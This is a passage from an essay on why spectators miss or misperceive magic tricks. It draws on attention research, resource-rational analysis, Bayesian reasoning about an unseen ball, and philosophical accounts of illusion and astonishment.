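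People can attend to an object and still miss it if they stop examining it too soon. In one experiment, people searched for particular items, such as a certain shoe, and for categories, such as any fruit. When the particular items were much more common, people missed the category items at seven times the rate of the particular ones. Wolfe and colleagues see no reason to think that people attended to the fruit less often. They suggest that recognising a lemon as a fruit takes longer than recognising a familiar shoe, and that people who were used to recognising items quickly moved on too soon.

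People also need more evidence before they accept something unlikely. In a 2013 experiment, radiologists searching lung scans for small white nodules missed a picture of a gorilla, although most of them looked at or near it. Their training directed their attention to small white shapes, and gorillas don't occur in lungs. Wolfe and colleagues think that many magic tricks likewise rely on guiding attention away from what matters.

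They conclude that people who make such errors aren't doing anything wrong. That seems right, but most of the errors are not strict limits, because the observer could have avoided them by using the same resources differently. Identifying 17 letters in a quarter of a second is beyond people's capacity, but they can examine each object for longer if they work more slowly, or accept unlikely possibilities on less evidence if they tolerate more false alarms. Limited capacity forces people to compromise, and they usually miss the object because of a sensible compromise. Those who missed the cigarette drop the first time noticed it the second time, which supports the view that the error was avoidable.

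Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, replied that a single explanation can hide important differences. A person who fails to report a cigarette might have:

- seen it and forgotten it
- seen it but lacked the confidence to say so
- seen it without noticing it, though researchers dispute whether this is possible
- seen only a blur
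- processed it without becoming conscious of it
- not seen it at all, perhaps because their eyes were moving

These failures have different remedies. Instructions or rewards can make people more willing to report what they saw, and rehearsal can help them remember it, but none of these will help someone who saw nothing. In a driving simulator, drivers sometimes failed to report an approaching motorcycle they had looked at directly. Their failure to report it was related to how many head movements they made between looking and reporting, which suggests they had seen the motorcycle and forgotten it.

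*Resource-rational analysis* offers a more general way to take account of limited capacity. Lieder (2020) defines rationality as the use of strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. In simplified form, the best strategy is the one with the highest value of

expected benefit of the result − expected cost in time and mental effort.

A spectator could question every assumption about the table, the cards, the volunteer and the magician's sleeves. They might solve one more trick, but they would miss much of the show, so they may be right not to try. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that models in which people make the best use of limited mental resources can reconcile people's impressive mental skills with their apparent irrationality.

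Stanovich's warning applies here too, because a researcher who can assume that mental effort is as burdensome as they like can make any blunder look like the best available strategy. The theory is informative only if it predicts when people will do better. If spectators leave an assumption unchecked because checking isn't worth the trouble, more of them should check it when they are offered a hundred pounds for a correct solution. If a large reward makes no difference, either they can't do better or they are using their resources badly.

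### When it pays to believe in an unseen ball

Grassi and Bartels (2021) base their account of magic in *Magic, Bayes and wows* on *predictive coding*, the theory that the brain continually predicts what its senses will register and responds to the errors in its predictions. A trick leads spectators to predict one thing and then shows them another, and the larger the mismatch, the greater the "wow". Grassi and Bartels define misdirection as anything that maximises this surprise. A magician can create new beliefs, exploit what spectators already know, or control what they attend to.

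A simple calculation shows why someone might sensibly believe in a ball that a magician never threw. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 99% of throwing gestures release a ball, and that people fail to see 30% of the balls released, perhaps because they glanced away. Suppose also that nobody ever sees a ball when there isn't one. Someone sees a throwing gesture but no ball. There are two ways this could happen:

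- The person threw a ball and the observer missed it: 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.297.
- The person threw nothing: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

The chance that there was a ball is therefore 0.297 / (0.297 + 0.01), or about 97%. An observer who always assumes a throw will be wrong on 1% of gestures, while one who believes only in balls they have seen will be wrong on 29.7%.

Now suppose the person making the gesture is a known magician who releases a ball only half the time. If the observer sees no ball, the chance that there was one is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.50), or about 23%.

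| | Everyday gestures | Known magician |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a gesture releases a ball | 99% | 50% |
| The same chance when the observer sees no ball | 97% | 23% |
| Errors from always assuming a throw | 1% | 50% |
| Errors from believing only in balls seen | 29.7% | 15% |

If more than about 77% of gestures release a ball, an observer who sees no ball should still assume that there was one, and otherwise should not.

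Spectators at a magic show can have good reason to believe in the throw. The figure of 50% would be hard to justify for the vanishing ball trick, because they have usually just watched the magician throw the ball twice and may not know that the third throw is the important one. If they think there is a 90% chance that he will throw it again, they should still be 73% sure that he did when they see no ball. Someone who has already seen the trick does not have this reason to believe in the throw.

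A spectator might also stop believing in the throw but still seem to see it. That would not be a flaw in their reasoning, because their belief would be correct. The illusion could persist because their visual system relies on past experience of thousands of ordinary throws, regardless of what they have learned about this one. Whether this happens with the vanishing ball is unknown.

The calculation shows what an observer should believe, but not why some people report seeing the ball when others don't. A researcher could make almost any mistake look reasonable by choosing a suitable starting probability, so that probability needs support from separate evidence. This trick provides some support, since an earlier real throw doubled the share of people who saw the illusion, as the account would predict.

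Surprise alone doesn't explain the experience of magic either. Winning a lottery is very surprising but doesn't seem impossible.

### Knowing better and still seeing it

Other illusions survive knowledge of the method. The hollow half shell, for example, still looks like a ball to people who know how the trick works. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who also took part in the debate about rationality, explains a similar illusion as the result of a useful rule. A flat disc with shading along its lower edge looks like a bump, but turning the page upside down makes it look like a hollow. The visual system treats the picture as a three-dimensional scene lit by a single source from above. Light falls that way in most of the places where people and their ancestors have lived, so the rule usually gives the right answer. It fails on a printed page, which is flat.

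Felin and colleagues prefer to say that such pictures have more than one reasonable interpretation. In a drawing of railway tracks running into the distance, two equal lines can look unequal because the upper one seems further away. The lines are equal as ink on paper, but the upper one is longer in the scene the picture shows. This is a fair defence of people who misjudge the drawing, but not of people fooled by the half shell, which is hollow under any interpretation, as anyone can check by turning it over.

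Some philosophers have drawn a much larger conclusion from illusions. Their *argument from illusion* runs roughly as follows:

1. A straight stick looks bent when it is half under water.
2. If something looks bent to a person, the person is aware of something that really is bent.
3. The stick isn't bent, so the person must be directly aware of something else, such as an image in the mind.
4. Seeing a straight stick that looks bent is much like seeing a bent one, so people are directly aware only of such images even when nothing misleads them.

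If the argument from illusion were right, a magic trick would only reveal a gap between mind and world that is always there. J. L. Austin attacked the argument in *Sense and Sensibilia*, lectures published in 1962 after his death. He saw nothing strange in the fact that a straight stick sometimes looks bent, and no need for a second, bent thing to explain it. One of his examples was a stage illusion called the Headless Woman, in which the audience sees a woman with her head in a black bag against a dark background, whether or not they know it.

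Austin also thought that the senses don't tell us anything, true or false, and that we make the mistakes in our judgements. On this view, the half shell looks just as a half shell should from the front, and someone who knows what it is makes no mistake. This is a good reason not to blame the spectator, but it may not fully account for the shell's effect on the felt length of a finger. That effect suggests that the visual system supplies a hidden half, so the shell does more than resemble a ball.

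Spectators' knowledge is also central to the philosopher Jason Leddington's 2016 account of magic. Rappert (2022) writes in *Performing Deception* that, for Leddington, the audience must know that an event is impossible, yet it must appear to happen. The magician therefore has to rule out every ordinary explanation the audience might think of. When David Copperfield seems to fly, for example, he passes through hoops to show that he isn't hanging from wires.

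If Leddington is right, astonishment depends on knowing how the world works. A young child who thinks people can fly would have less reason to be amazed by Copperfield than an adult who knows they can't. But the adult still wrongly believes that the hoops have ruled out wires or any similar support. So even if the audience need not believe that Copperfield is flying, as Leddington's account shows, they may still have false beliefs about the method.

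Rappert thinks this account sets too high a standard, since few tricks rule out every explanation and many card tricks seem only improbable or inexplicable. Bourne and Caddick Bourne's *Magic Tricks as Quasi-Miracles* offers an alternative based on incongruity between explanations rather than on a conflict between experience and belief. Both accounts allow a spectator to enjoy a trick without being taken in by the effect.

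### Which errors are hardest to excuse

The table applies the four positions to four kinds of error from the experiments described earlier.

| Error | Is it a flaw? | Is it no failure at all? | Is it a limit? | Is it the cost of a good rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a visible event | Seldom | Yes, if the person was doing something else | Partly | Usually |
| Seeing an illusion despite knowing better | No | Yes, as far as beliefs are concerned | Yes | Probably |
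| Inventing a reason for a choice | Often | No | Partly | Partly |
| Overestimating one's own noticing | Usually | No | At first | Only in everyday situations |

Illusions that persist even after a person learns how they work are the easiest to excuse. Someone who knows that the shell is hollow has corrected everything they can. Their visual system could perhaps have worked differently, but they can't choose to change it.

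Missed events are nearly as easy to excuse, even when people were trying to catch the magician. A spectator might watch whichever hand the magician isn't looking at, and this would have helped with the cigarette. But if audiences generally did this, magicians would start using the other hand. Stanovich calls an environment *hostile* when other people learn which cues someone relies on and arrange those cues for their own benefit, as advertisers do. In such an environment, a rule that would have exposed one trick may make the next one easier to perform. A spectator is at fault only if they ignored a check that would have worked in most cases and taken little effort, such as looking inside a box when the magician invited them to.

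Invented reasons are harder to excuse. When an experimenter secretly swaps two photographs, a person who is fooled makes two mistakes. They accept the photograph in their hand as the one they chose, and then they give a reason for choosing it. The first mistake plainly comes from following a good rule, because outside such experiments people almost always get what they chose.

The second mistake is to present a guess as a memory, as when someone says they chose a woman for her earrings although only the rejected woman wore any. They could just as easily have said "I suppose it was the earrings" or "I don't know." People can answer this way, since most of those influenced by a force when choosing a card did not invent a reason for their choice.

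People who invent reasons still have two partial excuses. They may be unable to tell a remembered reason from one they have just thought of, which would be a limit. They may also think "I don't know" is unhelpful when the experimenter has asked for a reason. A fair test would be to tell people beforehand that "I don't know" is a good answer, and reward them for giving only reasons they clearly remember. If they still invented as many reasons, the limit would be the better explanation.

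Overconfidence about what one would notice is the hardest error to excuse, although it begins innocently. Wolfe and colleagues point out that people get a rough impression of a whole scene even when they have examined only a few parts of it. People are also poor at knowing where their attention has been, and surprisingly bad at knowing where they have looked. In ordinary life, people who miss something often never find out, so they have little chance to learn how much they miss. Someone who has never thought about the matter can therefore reasonably suppose that they would notice something as conspicuous as a gorilla.

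Most people have plenty of indirect evidence that they miss things. They have overlooked keys that were in front of them, found typing errors in something they had carefully checked, and watched other people miss things. They can use this evidence without getting any better at seeing, by concluding less from having seen nothing. Trusting one's own noticing may do little harm on a walk through a park, where nobody is trying to hide anything, but at a magic show or a séance it helps keep the method hidden.

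Suppose a spectator thinks there is a 50% chance that the magician will drop the cigarette in plain view, and then sees nothing fall. If the spectator believes they would notice 95% of such drops, they will put the chance that it fell at 0.025 / 0.525, or about 5%. But only two of the twenty people in the live experiment noticed the drop. A spectator who knew that the chance of noticing was only 10% would use the same rule and get the correct answer, 0.45 / 0.95, or about 47%.
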